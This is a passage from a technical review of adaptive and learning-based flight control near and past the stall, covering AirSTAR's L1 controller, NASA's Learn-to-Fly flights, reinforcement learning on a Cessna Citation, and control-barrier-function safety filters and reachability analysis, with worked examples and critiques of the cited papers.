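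The other changes qualify the claim that a controller designed at one condition worked past the stall. The added roll damping covers the region around the stall, where engineers expected from the tunnel data that the aircraft would lose its natural damping and drop a wing. Gregory, Xargay and colleagues add in *L1 Adaptive Control Law in support of Large Flight Envelope Modeling Work* that the filters and adaptation rate were the same everywhere but the desired response changed past the stall. The team used much less aerodynamic data than gain scheduling or dynamic inversion would need, but some of it came from beyond the stall.

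The aircraft stalls at an angle of attack of about 12 degrees. In September 2010, the controller held it at 18 degrees, then followed commands to step down to 15, up to 20 and back to 15. In May 2011, the controller held the angle at 12 degrees while a test signal moved the ailerons and the aircraft was free to roll and sideslip. This let engineers compare the motion with wind-tunnel tests in which a rig had rocked the model.

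University of Illinois' *AirSTAR*, a summary by the group that developed L1 control, calls L1 the only control law to have flown past the stall on this aircraft. That claim looks doubtful, because Gregory and colleagues state that NASA had also cleared direct stick control for stalled flight, and they compare the two. They report that L1 control let the pilot stay near the stall for longer and with less effort, but they give no figures for the difference.

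### Where the controls ran out

Some tests required more than the control surfaces could deliver. To calibrate the sideslip sensors, the pilot had to hold the aircraft in flat turns at up to 8 degrees of sideslip. Sideslip makes the aircraft roll, which the ailerons have to counter. The aircraft held 8 degrees to one side, although the ailerons saturated, but reached only about 7.5 degrees to the other.

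The second turn remained stable because the controller used the rudder as well as the ailerons to control roll. When the pilot pushed the stick against the roll, the controller reduced the rudder deflection, which lowered the sideslip to an angle the ailerons could counter. Gregory and colleagues had not expected this benefit. They believe the aircraft would have rolled out of control if the controller had used the rudder only to control sideslip.

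A test in May 2011 went further. The controller slowly raised the angle of attack through the stall towards a commanded 30 degrees, with small test movements added to the surface commands. The tunnel data predicted a loss of control between 22 and 28 degrees, beginning with a sideways swing of the nose at about 24. Times are in seconds after the elevator saturated:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
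| 0 | The elevator saturates, which limits the steady angle of attack to about 25 degrees |
| 3 | The ailerons saturate, the rudder comes close, the angle of attack begins to oscillate and the nose swings sideways |
| 6 | The aircraft departs fully, with large roll rates and bank angles |

The pilot started the recovery immediately, and the aircraft returned to normal flight. Gregory and colleagues conclude that the controller tracked precisely at the edge of controllability, even with saturated surfaces. This describes the flat turns fairly well but overstates the controller's performance in the May test, in which the aircraft never settled at the commanded 30 degrees and then departed from controlled flight. The controller delayed the departure and, by their account, made the recovery more predictable, but it could not make up for the lack of control moment.

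The wind-tunnel data correctly predicted both the angle and the form of the departure in this test. However, the flying model was the same size as the tunnel model, so the test did not check the effects of scale, and a full-size airliner might depart at a different angle.

The developers of L1 control had described a similar limit before these flights. Xargay and colleagues write that it isn't reasonable to rely on a control system to compensate for uncertainty outside the modelled envelope, because the aircraft may not be controllable there. In their view, an adaptive controller should keep the aircraft from leaving that envelope, and its response in the first two or three seconds after a failure or upset matters most.

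## NASA's Learn-to-Fly aircraft and safe exploration

Engineers had wind-tunnel data on flight beyond the stall before AirSTAR flew there. NASA's Learn-to-Fly project tried to do without most of this preparation. The aircraft would measure its own aerodynamics and adjust its controller to match, expanding the modelled envelope as it flew. But an aircraft has to enter a new flight condition, at least briefly, before it can measure anything there.

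NASA began with the modelling, which it tested on a crewed jet. *Learn-To-Fly Project Overview* (Brandon, 2014) describes flights of an Impala MB-326M with the National Test Pilot School, the last of them in February 2014. The pilot moved all the controls at once in irregular patterns while the flight condition changed, and some manoeuvres went as far as spins and departures from controlled flight. Conventional flight tests instead gather data around one steady condition, one axis at a time, and engineers later combine the results. A computer in the Impala's rear cockpit fitted a single model to the data and checked it against other manoeuvres. Green or red lights indicated whether the model was good enough.

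Later flights, at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia, used small uncrewed aircraft and let the model change the controller. *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, by Snyder, Bacon and colleagues, reports on 13 flights with two types of aircraft. The E1 was a powered racing airplane built from a radio-control kit. Woodstock was a glider with joined wings, a moving tail and ten control surfaces on the wings and their tips.

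### The identification loop

The loop ran continuously in flight:

1. The computer added small test movements to the commands for every control surface.
2. It calculated the force and moment coefficients from the measured accelerations and rotation rates, 50 times per second.
3. It fitted each coefficient as a weighted sum of terms, such as the angle of attack, the elevator deflection and the product of the two. Five times per second, it worked out which terms were statistically significant and what their weights were.
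4. The controller used the resulting model to set its gains and to divide its commands among the control surfaces.

Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan explain in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* that each test movement is a sum of sine waves. The waves for different control surfaces are orthogonal, so the computer can separate each surface's effect even though all the surfaces move at once. The movements average to zero and have low peaks, so they barely disturb the flight path.

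The fit uses least squares, which picks the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. In the simplest case, a moment m depends only on a deflection δ, so m = b δ, and the estimate of b is

b̂ = Σ δ m / Σ δ²

The computer only has to store the two sums. The estimation is recursive because the computer updates both sums with each new measurement and can then discard the measurement. Learn-to-Fly's algorithm does the equivalent for many terms at once, with 25 candidate terms for the E1's rolling moment. Snyder, Bacon and colleagues regard this memory as the difference between learning and adaptive control.

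The algorithm saves storage by discarding old measurements, so if a term is missing from the list of candidates, the algorithm can't add it later and fit it to the whole flight. Someone has to work out the form of the equations in advance, including terms for any effect that appears only past the stall.

The choice of terms caused trouble in simulations of Woodstock. When modelling and control ran together, some control surfaces buzzed at high frequency, and the estimated effects of the tip surfaces and the elevator were wrong by 30% and sometimes 50%. The problem went away after the team changed the list of terms, including removing the cube of the angle of attack. A cubic term can fit well within the measured range but be badly wrong outside it. An error of 0.00001 in the weight of that term changes the pitching-moment coefficient by 0.01 at 10 degrees and by 0.27 at 30 degrees.

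The main controller used dynamic inversion, which cancels the modelled aerodynamics, plus an adaptive correction for the remaining error. It calculated its pitch gains from the model:

ω = √(q̄ S c |C_mα| / I), K_q = 2 ζ ω, K_α = ω / (2 ζ)

C_mα is the slope of the pitching-moment coefficient against angle of attack, I is the moment of inertia in pitch, and ζ is the damping ratio, set to 0.8. The gain K_α turns an error in angle of attack into a commanded pitch rate, and the gain K_q turns an error in pitch rate into a commanded acceleration. These gains keep the aircraft's natural speed of response and add enough damping for smooth tracking.

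*Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* (Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez, 2026) describes a similar controller for the Cessna Citation X. Dynamic inversion uses a model built from recursive estimates, and a neural network corrects the remaining errors.

### Good control hides the aircraft's dynamics

A good controller suppresses disturbances, and the test movements are disturbances. The better the aircraft holds steady, the less its motion reveals.

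Feedback also mixes up the causes of that motion. Suppose the pitching moment is m = a α + b δ, and the controller always sets δ = −2 α. The data then contain only

m = (a − 2 b) α

An aircraft with a = 1 and b = 1 gives m = −α, and so does one with a = 3 and b = 2. The second is three times as unstable and has an elevator twice as strong, but no amount of this data can distinguish it from the first. The computer needs elevator movements that don't simply follow the angle of attack. If these have a typical size E, the measurements have noise of size σ, and there are N independent samples, the error in b is roughly

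σ / (E √N)

If the controller halves the size of the test movements, the computer needs four times as much data for the same accuracy, so the aircraft flies with a poor model for longer. Larger test movements would shorten that time, but near the stall they could push the aircraft past the angle of attack it is cautiously approaching.

In simulations of an L1 version of the controller, Snyder and colleagues found that rejecting disturbances too strongly made it harder to identify a model. The earlier team had also tried a simpler controller with mostly fixed gains, which steered by pitch and bank angle much as a radio-control pilot would. It distorted the test movements less and gave better estimates in level flight. In manoeuvres, the estimates of control effect were still wrong by 30% until the team changed the list of model terms.

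### The E1 flights

A pilot with a radio transmitter handled the E1's takeoffs and landings. He could flip a switch to return to direct control at any time, so the experiments put the aircraft at little risk. The first guess at the E1's aerodynamics came from a completely different aircraft of similar size.

In the early flights, the pilot flew the aircraft while the computer built the model, and the automatic controller then took over with the model frozen. In later flights, modelling and control ran at the same time. The main controller followed its commands well in both arrangements, and it also worked during an approach to a stall.

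The team then made the E1 artificially less stable. For pitch, a hidden feedback loop moved the left elevator as the angle of attack changed. The static margin measures pitch stability as a percentage of the wing chord, and a negative value means the aircraft is unstable.

| Flight | Artificial change | Automatic controller | Radio-control pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Static margin about −10% | Stabilised the aircraft and flew to the waypoint | Coped, with large stick movements |
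| 10 | Roughly neutral stability in roll | Settled after a few roll oscillations | Large oscillations at first, still difficult on the second attempt |
| 11 | Static margin −16% to −20% (the paper gives both) | Settled after a couple of pitch oscillations | Barely kept control with full or nearly full stick |

The result of Flight 11 is especially impressive because, for the first few seconds, the controller was still using a model of a stable aircraft. Dynamic inversion based on that model made the instability worse. The adaptive correction had to keep the aircraft flyable until there was enough data to show that it was unstable. On a less stable aircraft, the motion might grow too fast for the correction to do this.

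The accuracy of the estimates is harder to judge, because Snyder, Bacon and colleagues mostly assess them by their consistency between flights and by how well the aircraft flew. The estimated roll damping fell by 30% during one flight but stayed in roughly the same range in the three others they compared. A 30% fall would make the aircraft take about 1.4 times as long to reach a steady roll rate, not 3.33 times as the paper states. The model also had no terms for thrust, so the effects of the E1's powerful motor ended up in the aerodynamic terms.

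The simpler controller flew once, with a frozen model. It worked when the pilot handed over control at the target speed. But when he handed over at half that speed, the controller kept gains suited to slow flight while the automatic throttle sped the aircraft up. The roll gain was 0.5, compared with 0.06 in the successful test. The aircraft began an unstable roll oscillation, and the pilot used a switch to take back control. The team knew how to fix the software oversight, but without the switch they could have lost the aircraft.

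### The two Woodstock flights

Woodstock had no motor, so the team released it from a tethered balloon. The aircraft started with almost no airspeed and an angle of attack well beyond 90 degrees, where the initial model was very unlikely to be accurate.

On the first flight, the controller immediately commanded the nose up. The tail rose, struck the balloon's support structure and broke its drive. The glider tucked its nose under and spiralled upside down to the ground.

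The second glider cleared the structure and began to recover. It soon had to turn because the test range was small, and it dropped into a stalled spiral, apparently before the computer had learned to control it. A faulty altimeter then switched the controller into a landing mode designed on the assumption that the aircraft isn't stalled. The controller raised the nose to reach the desired glide path, which kept the glider stalled. At some point the spiral reversed direction, but the glider never recovered.

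Aerospace America's report of several successful Learn-to-Fly flights is fair for the E1, but Snyder, Bacon and colleagues conclude from the Woodstock flights that the system doesn't yet work on every aircraft. Woodstock had a tail that could hit the balloon and a bad altimeter, so its losses don't show that the learning system alone was at fault. The starting conditions probably mattered a lot too. The E1 began each experiment in steady flight with a pilot who could fly it, whereas Woodstock had to learn to fly during its recovery.

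### How test pilots expand an envelope

Safe exploration means gathering data in new conditions while keeping the risk of an unrecoverable state below a set limit. Test pilots have long done something similar when they expand the tested envelope of a new aircraft.

Flight-test teams begin at a speed, height and angle of attack where engineers are confident of the aircraft's behaviour. The engineers predict how the aircraft will respond at a slightly more demanding condition. The pilot flies there, makes small control movements and returns, and the engineers compare the response with the prediction. If the two agree and enough control remains, the engineers clear the next step. If they disagree, the pilot stays within the conditions already cleared until someone has explained the difference. For stall and spin tests, the crew starts high, and the aircraft often carries a tail parachute that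 can stop a spin.

This method is slow and relies on judgement about how large the next step can be. An algorithm has to replace that judgement with an explicit assumption.

### Gaussian processes and a region of proven stability

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues published one such algorithm in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They divide the motion into a known part and an unknown part:

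x_next = h(x, u) + g(x, u)

Here x is the present state, u is the command, h is an approximate model, and g is the model's unknown error. The algorithm estimates g with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar inputs give similar outputs. The method predicts g and gives an uncertainty σ, which is small near existing measurements and grows with distance from them. Adding the prediction to h gives the expected next state μ. With a chosen high probability, the true next state lies within βσ of μ for every state and command, where β depends on how smooth g is and how much data there is.

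To turn these bounds into a safe region, the algorithm uses a Lyapunov function v, the energy-like quantity that also appears in stability proofs for adaptive controllers. It is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. The algorithm looks for the largest c such that, for every state with 0 < v(x) ≤ c,

largest possible v(x_next) < v(x)

"Largest possible" means the largest over every next state within the confidence bounds. If the condition holds, v falls at every step, so a system that starts in this region stays there and moves towards the target. The computer checks the condition on a grid of states and uses the smoothness assumption to extend the result to the states in between.

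The algorithm then repeatedly takes a measurement where the uncertainty σ inside the safe region is greatest, updates the Gaussian process, improves the policy and recalculates the region. As σ shrinks, the condition usually holds for a larger c, so the region grows. The algorithm has to start with a policy already known to be stable in some small region. The E1's pilot and switch served an equivalent purpose, but Woodstock began its flights outside any such region.

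Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum balanced upright by a motor with limited torque. Like an unstable aircraft with a limited elevator, the pendulum can't recover beyond a certain angle. A neural-network policy improved with experience, and the pendulum never fell.

### When the stall breaks the smoothness assumption

A simple calculation shows how much depends on smoothness. Let the control margin m be the nose-down pitching-moment coefficient still available with full elevator, and assume that it falls by at most L for each degree of angle of attack. If someone has measured the margin at α₀, then at a higher angle α

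m(α) ≥ m(α₀) − L (α − α₀)

Suppose the measured margin is 0.04 at 10 degrees and L is 0.01 per degree. The right-hand side reaches zero at 10 + 0.04/0.01 = 14 degrees, so the calculation clears the aircraft to that angle. If the stall makes the real slope 0.03 per degree, the aircraft would run out of control margin at 10 + 0.04/0.03 = 11.3 degrees, well inside the cleared range.

A pilot can catch this error in time by taking small steps. Suppose the margin falls by 0.01 per degree up to 11 degrees and by 0.03 per degree beyond. If it is 0.03 at 11 degrees, it is 0.015 at 11.5, when under the assumption it should be at least 0.025. A pilot who increases the angle in half-degree steps therefore finds the problem at 11.5 degrees, while one who goes straight from 11 to 12 arrives with no margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues' rule of measuring where the uncertainty is greatest tends to favour states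 far from existing data, so on an aircraft it would need a separate limit on step size.

Even small steps leave little margin for gusts. At 30 metres per second, an upward gust of 3 metres per second adds nearly six degrees to the angle of attack.

Engineers could assume the steeper slope, L = 0.03, from the start. The measurement at 10 degrees would then clear the aircraft only to 11.3 degrees, so exploration would be slower but safe in this example. However, measurements below the stall would show a slope of about 0.01 and give engineers no reason to choose 0.03. Smoothness assumptions are weakest where data are missing because the evidence for them comes from conditions with different airflow. NASA's airliner model showed this kind of change in the wind tunnel as its outer wing stalled.

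A Gaussian process has the same weakness. Its settings determine how quickly the unknown function can vary, and engineers often fit them to the data they already have. Once the settings are fixed, the uncertainty at a given angle depends on where the measurements were taken and how noisy they are, but not on the measured values. A surprisingly low margin at 11.5 degrees would therefore lower the predicted margin beyond that angle without widening the uncertainty. Hysteresis is a further problem because the algorithm would need to include some measure of the airflow's recent history in the state.

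Wind-tunnel tests or airflow computations could provide a realistic limit on the slope, even if they weren't accurate enough for a full aerodynamic table. Safe exploration would then need less prior data than a simulator does, but still some from beyond the stall.

### Reinforcement learning on a crewed Citation

Most learned policies for aircraft finish training in a simulator. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) had a controller learn from scratch during crewed flights of a Cessna Citation II, a business jet that Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate for research. They believe this was the first such demonstration on an aircraft certified under Europe's rules for large aeroplanes. A journal version, *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight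 Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, makes the broader claim that reinforcement learning for flight control had until then been limited to models of aircraft. But Bristol had already flown small aircraft with policies trained in simulation.

The Citation's controller estimates a local model of how small changes in the commands affect the motion:

Δx_next = F Δx + G Δδ

F describes how the present change in motion carries over to the next step, and G describes the effect of the control surfaces. The controller then picks the change in deflection that minimises

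Q e² + R δ² + γ V(x_next)

Here e is the error in pitch or roll rate, and Q and R set the relative penalties on errors and control movements. V, the learned part, estimates all future penalties as a quadratic function of the state, and γ is the discount factor. The controller had no prior model of the aircraft, but the team had used a detailed simulation to choose Q, R and γ.

Konatala and colleagues relied on a series of practical protections:

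- The controller handled only pitch or only roll in each trial, while the other control surfaces stayed at their steady settings.
- It followed mild automatic commands, with no pilot commands in the loop.
- The team first flew the model estimation alone, then added training, and only then tested the learned control.
- Engineers on board could disengage or reset the controller, and watched a live comparison of predicted and measured motion.
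- The controller discarded everything it had learned after each trial.

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the preparations and adds flights from December 2023. The team used a search algorithm to find the combination of errors in the simulated aircraft that made the controller perform worst, then retuned the controller for that case. Most of the aerodynamic errors went up to 10%, far less than the errors in airliner databases past the stall. The team also planned to connect the flight software to a simulated aircraft in real time, but the necessary model wasn't available.

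The flight tests consisted of 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023. In each of the first ten, the controller learned a model and froze it, then learned its costs and froze those. In the other 26, it kept learning throughout the trial.

| Method | Trials | Failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn, then freeze | 10 | 5 | Wrong signs for elevator effect (2), drift away from level flight (2), oscillation in roll (1) |
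| Learn continuously | 26 | 2 | Flaps extended to 40 degrees and retracted while the controller was active |

The team's standard for success was fairly lenient, since some trials with an oscillatory response passed. The two methods are also hard to compare, because the team changed the test movements and gained experience as the trials went on. Even so, the later results were repeatable. The controller kept following its roll commands when the crew lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps to 15 degrees during a trial.

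The two trials with wrong signs were the most serious. The controller had estimated that the elevator worked backwards, so it first moved the nose in the wrong direction, and the aircraft entered what the team calls an off-nominal flight condition. The estimator's short memory may have contributed. It updated 1,000 times per second and reduced the weight of each past measurement by about 0.4% at every update, giving it a memory of roughly a quarter of a second. A memory this short allows fast adaptation but makes the estimates sensitive to noise. Freezing the model while an estimate was wrong kept the error in place for the rest of the trial, whereas continuous learning could correct it.

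The Citation drifted in roll because learning required excitation. The aircraft slowly rolls away from level flight if nobody corrects it, and the controller made no corrections during the first 20 to 25 seconds of learning. The first test pattern also pushed the aircraft more to one side than the other. In one later trial, the team used symmetrical movements and shortened the learning phases, but the controller then froze its parameters before they had settled.

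All the trials took place in ordinary flight, at speeds of 91 to 106 metres per second and altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 metres. The Citation responds almost linearly in much of its envelope, so the tests provide little evidence about flight near the stall. The team also didn't validate the controller in turbulence, with a failed engine or with a pilot giving the commands. The controller's protections were sensible for the conditions tested, but it didn't calculate a region of proven stability, as Berkenkamp and colleagues' method would.

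Konatala and colleagues suggest running the estimator more slowly or penalising estimates that have the wrong sign. The penalty is easy to justify in ordinary flight, where the direction of the elevator's effect is known. It is riskier past the stall, because an aileron there can cause enough sideways swing to roll the aircraft the opposite way, and the controller would then penalise a correct estimate.

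## Safety filters for learned control of fixed-wing aircraft

A safety filter passes a learned controller's commands through unchanged unless one would break a stated limit, in which case it automatically substitutes the nearest command that stays within that limit. This is a smaller correction than disengaging the controller, as engineers on board the Citation could do when its controller had learned something wrong, or handing control to another system, as a run-time monitor does. The filter works with any controller because it acts only on the commands, but it needs its own model of the aircraft to predict what each command will do.

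### How a filter limits the angle of attack

Suppose the angle of attack α has to stay below α_max. The standard tool is a control barrier function, which in the simplest case is just the remaining margin:

h = α_max − α

The aircraft keeps the limit as long as h is not negative. A filter that did nothing until h reached zero would act too late, because an aircraft can't stop rotating instantly. The filter therefore limits how fast the margin may shrink:

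dh/dt ≥ −γ h

Engineers choose the positive number γ. In the worst permitted case, the margin shrinks at exactly this rate, which gives h(t) = h(0) × e^(−γt). This gets ever closer to zero but never becomes negative. Because dh/dt equals −dα/dt, the condition also reads

dα/dt ≤ γ (α_max − α)

With a limit of 15 degrees, a current angle of 13 degrees and γ = 2 per second, the angle may rise by at most 4 degrees per second. If the policy commands a rate of 3 degrees per second, the filter leaves it unchanged, but it reduces a command of 7 to 4, the nearest permitted value.

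When there are several control surfaces and limits, the computer looks for the permitted set of commands with the smallest sum of squared changes from the requested set. Autenrieb (2025) derives this version in *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* and applies it to a simulated missile.

The angle-of-attack limit can also vary with speed. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses the lower of the stall angle and the angle at which the load on the aircraft becomes too high. Suppose an aircraft is flying at a speed where it can just stay level at 15 degrees. At twice that speed, the same angle gives four times the lift, so a structural limit of 2.5 times the aircraft's weight would cap the angle at about 9.4 degrees.

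### What a model error costs

The calculation so far assumes that the angle changes exactly as commanded. Let c be the commanded rate, and let the real aircraft add an error d of at most D in either direction:

dα/dt = c + d

To keep the limit in the worst case, the filter has to require

c ≤ γ (α_max − α) − D

At an angle of attack of 13 degrees, if the error could be as large as 3 degrees per second, the filter lets the angle increase by only 1 degree per second. If the error could exceed 4 degrees per second, the filter has to reduce the angle, although the aircraft is still 2 degrees below its limit. With an error bound of D, the aircraft can settle no higher than α_max − D/γ, even if the actual error is zero.

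| Largest error D (degrees per second) | Permitted rate at 13 degrees | Highest steady angle with no actual error (degrees) | Lift lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 15 | None |
| 1 | 3 | 14.5 | 3% |
| 3 | 1 | 13.5 | 10% |
| 5 | −1 | 12.5 | 17% |

The last column assumes lift is proportional to the angle. An aircraft with 17% less lift available has to fly about 10% faster to stay level, and it can't turn as tightly. Better data would recover this performance without any change to the aircraft.

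A larger γ also reduces the loss. With γ = 10 and D = 3, the aircraft loses only 0.3 degrees. But with this γ and no model error, the filter would let the angle rise at 20 degrees per second when two degrees remain, and the aircraft would have to slow that rise at γ²h, or 200 degrees per second squared. With γ = 2, it would have to slow the rise at only 8 degrees per second squared. On the S-2 at 30 metres per second, these figures correspond to pitching-moment coefficients of roughly 0.2 and 0.008. The strength of the elevator therefore limits γ, and that strength is uncertain near the stall.

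### A learned correction behind a filter

Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, combine a safety filter with a learned controller for a simulated fixed-wing drone. Dynamic inversion provides most of the control, and the learned policy corrects for errors in the inversion's model of the aircraft.

The simulated moments depend on angle of attack, sideslip, rotation rates and control deflections. During training, the team varied the basic moments and the effects of the control surfaces. The paper doesn't give the size of these variations, so it's hard to judge how difficult the task was.

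The policy outputs 12 numbers, which set how fast 12 estimates of the model's errors change. Three are estimates of errors in angular acceleration, one for each axis, and nine are estimates of errors in the effects of the ailerons, elevator and rudder. The controller keeps the estimates within fixed bounds and uses them to adjust its commands to the control surfaces. This is much like ordinary adaptive control, except that the rule for changing the estimates is learned in training instead of written by an engineer. The policy also receives the three previous sets of observations, which help it infer how this particular aircraft responds.

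The filter limits bank and pitch to 30 degrees in either direction, and the roll, pitch and yaw rates to 100, 60 and 50 degrees per second. The elevator sets the pitch acceleration, so it can't change the pitch rate instantly. For the two angles, the team therefore applies the barrier condition twice:

ψ = dh/dt + γ₁ h, dψ/dt ≥ −γ₂ ψ

If ψ starts positive, the second condition keeps it from becoming negative, and this in turn keeps h from becoming negative.

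The filter by Raguse and colleagues does not limit angle of attack, so it would not necessarily prevent a stall, even when the nose is level. They assume that a separate outer-loop controller keeps angle of attack, sideslip, speed and altitude stable.

#### The disturbance observer

To avoid setting aside a margin for the largest possible model error, the filter estimates the present error. Let Δ be the difference between the real and modelled angular acceleration. The disturbance observer uses the measured rotation rates to update its estimate Δ̂, which follows

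dΔ̂/dt = Λ (Δ − Δ̂)

Λ sets how quickly the estimate converges toward Δ. After the start-up period, the estimation error is at most the fastest rate of change of Δ divided by Λ, and the filter needs a margin only for this error.

In the angle-of-attack example, suppose the error can reach 3 degrees per second but changes by at most 2 degrees per second each second. With Λ = 10, the remainder is 0.2 degrees per second, and the highest steady angle rises from 13.5 to 14.9 degrees, which recovers almost all the lost performance. But if a stall could make the error change by 30 degrees per second each second, the remainder would be 3 degrees per second again, and the observer would bring no guaranteed benefit. Engineers still need to know how abruptly the aerodynamics can change, as they do with Berkenkamp and colleagues' smoothness assumption.

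#### Keeping the policy from working against the filter

When the filter reduces a command, the aircraft falls behind its target. An adaptive policy could mistake this for a model error and push harder, and the filter would then have to intervene more strongly. Raguse and colleagues prevent this by changing the reference model, which calculates how the tracking error should behave. In simplified form, the actual error e and the reference error e_r follow

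de/dt = −K e + a + Δ − v

de_r/dt = −K e_r − v

Here K is the feedback gain, a is the learned correction, and v is the effect of the filter's intervention. The policy tries to reduce the difference e_m = e − e_r. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

de_m/dt = −K e_m + a + Δ

Pseudo-control hedging cancels the filter's effect, so the policy responds only to the model error. Engineers originally developed the technique for saturated control surfaces. Dydek and colleagues' X-15 controller similarly removed the part of its error caused by saturation.

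#### Results

The test flight included turns, a 250-metre climb and an increase in speed from 30 to 40 metres per second. Dynamic inversion alone followed the bank and yaw-rate commands satisfactorily, but it followed the pitch commands poorly and exceeded the bank limit. With the learned correction, filter and hedging, the drone followed all three commands accurately as long as they stayed within the limits. At about 35 and 65 seconds, the outer loop commanded attitudes beyond the limits, and the filter kept the drone within the limits. Without hedging, the policy's estimates grew until they reached their bounds.

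The last comparison is good evidence that hedging solves a real problem, because the team changed nothing else. The first comparison is less informative because it adds the learned correction and the filter together, and the filter alone might have fixed the bank violation. The team also reports no results for a conventional adaptive controller on the same flight, so the results don't establish that learning the adaptation rule is better than writing one by hand.

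The mathematics is based on the assumption that the control surfaces can correct for every model error. This is reasonable in ordinary flight, but past the stall a rudder can lose most of its effect, so even a perfect estimate of the error might not help.

### Stability while the filter is active

A filter that changes the surface commands also changes the feedback loop that engineers designed. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a simple unstable system. Its controller had a gain margin of 8.1 decibels, so the loop gain could rise to about 2.5 times its original value before the system went unstable. When the filter held the system's rate of motion at a limit, the margin fell to zero, probably because the feedback could no longer steer the position.

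One proposed method filters the target given to the controller and leaves the controller unchanged. If the pilot or policy requests an angle of attack of 20 degrees and the limit is 15, the filter gives the controller a target it can follow without exceeding the limit. The filter calculates this target using a combined model of the aircraft and controller. In a simulation of a missile at 2.7 times the speed of sound, the filter kept the angle of attack within 15 degrees and the pitch rate within 30 degrees per second, although the requested angle repeatedly exceeded its limit.

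The paper's claim that this preserves the stability margins is too strong. By its own analysis, an active filter still changes the feedback, because the target the filter sets depends on the aircraft's state. On the missile, activating a filter cut the gain margin from 16.4 to 7.6 decibels. This filter acts on the fin command according to the text but on the target according to the table, so the figures don't show which design is better. The paper also calls 7.6 decibels very close to instability, although it earlier calls 8.1 typical of flight control.

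### Reachability and saturated controls

The barrier condition is useful only if some available command satisfies it. Suppose the angle of attack is rising at v degrees per second and full nose-down elevator can slow the rise by at most A degrees per second squared. Before it stops, the angle will increase by another v²/(2A). The aircraft can keep its 15-degree limit only if

α + v²/(2A) ≤ 15

At 13 degrees with A = 50, the aircraft can stop a rise of up to about 14 degrees per second. If the elevator is half as strong (A = 25), it can stop only 10. A model with A = 50 would therefore classify a rise of 12 degrees per second as safe when it is too fast for an aircraft with A = 25. Once the elevator saturates, the filter has no permitted command left. It can apply full deflection, but the aircraft will still pass the limit.

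Safety limits can also conflict. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) combines stall and overspeed protection with a minimum altitude. A slow aircraft descending towards that altitude may need more lift to stay above it than it can produce without stalling. Either limit would be easy to keep on its own, but to keep both, the filter has to intervene before they become incompatible.

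Reachability analysis calculates which states allow the aircraft to keep its limits. These states differ from the recoverable set, because the aircraft has to stay within its limits throughout, not just return to normal flight. A basic version works like this:

1. Divide all combinations of angle, rate and other variables into a grid, and give each cell its margin h.
2. For each cell, calculate where every available command would lead under the worst disturbance, and find the command with the best result.
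3. If that result is lower than the cell's present value, replace the value with it.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing or the calculation covers the required time.

For a short time step, each update is

V_new(x) = min [V(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state)]

Here u is the command and d is the disturbance. According to the model, the aircraft can stay within its limits from any cell where V is still positive. A filter can use V instead of the simple margin h, so that it intervenes while the controls are still strong enough to keep the aircraft within those limits.

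The drawback is that a large grid makes the calculation slow. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, use a more accurate form of this calculation on a workstation graphics processor. A grid with 31 points for each of four variables has about 920,000 cells, and the calculation takes 16 milliseconds. With 51 points per variable, it takes 0.22 seconds, too slow for most inner control loops. They call this the "4D ceiling".

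Raguse and colleagues' aircraft model has ten variables. A grid with 31 points per variable would have about 820 trillion cells, and storing one set of values would take 3.3 petabytes. Even if each cell took no longer to compute than in the four-variable case, the calculation would take about five and a half months. Engineers could analyse pitch motion alone with about four variables, but that would leave out departures in roll and yaw.

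Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. Such a network is hard to check on a problem that can't be solved on a grid. *ConDR* (2026), for example, has no exact solution for comparison on its systems with nine and 13 variables.

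*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) simulates quadrotor flights starting from states that the networks classify as safe. Its method led to collisions in 0.004% to 0.16% of flights, while the collision rate for an earlier method reached 13.2% in one setting. These tests are useful, but a low collision rate does not guarantee safety, and the tests use the same equations as the training.

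### Protection without stated limits

Someone still has to choose the 15 degrees. *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection* (Antonakis and Kraïem, 2026), from the French aerospace research centre ONERA, tries to remove this step. It uses the uncertainty of a model learned from flight data to decide where the aircraft may go.

They train a neural network to predict the aircraft's next state from its present state and commands. They also estimate how much the predictions would vary if the training data had been slightly different. This variation is usually small near the recorded flights and grows quickly away from them. The protection then works as follows:

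1. Ten times per second, the network predicts the next four seconds of flight.
2. The computer compares the uncertainty of each prediction with a threshold, set at ten times the uncertainty over the training data.
3. If a prediction exceeds the threshold, the computer calculates how earlier control movements would reduce the excess.
4. It adds a small correction to the pilot's aileron, elevator and rudder commands, then repeats the process with new measurements.

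There is also a penalty on the correction's control effort, which keeps the correction near zero when the aircraft is in no danger of leaving familiar conditions.

Antonakis and Kraïem trained the network on four recordings from an aerobatic aircraft simulator, 362 seconds in all. They tested the protection on four more. In a gentle flight, it barely changed the commands. In the other three, aggressive control movements had originally caused stalls and departures, with angles of attack as high as 50 degrees. With protection, the angle of attack and sideslip stayed within 15 degrees. This is impressive for a method with no stated limit on either angle, but four recordings are too few to show how often it would fail.

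#### A boundary missing from the data

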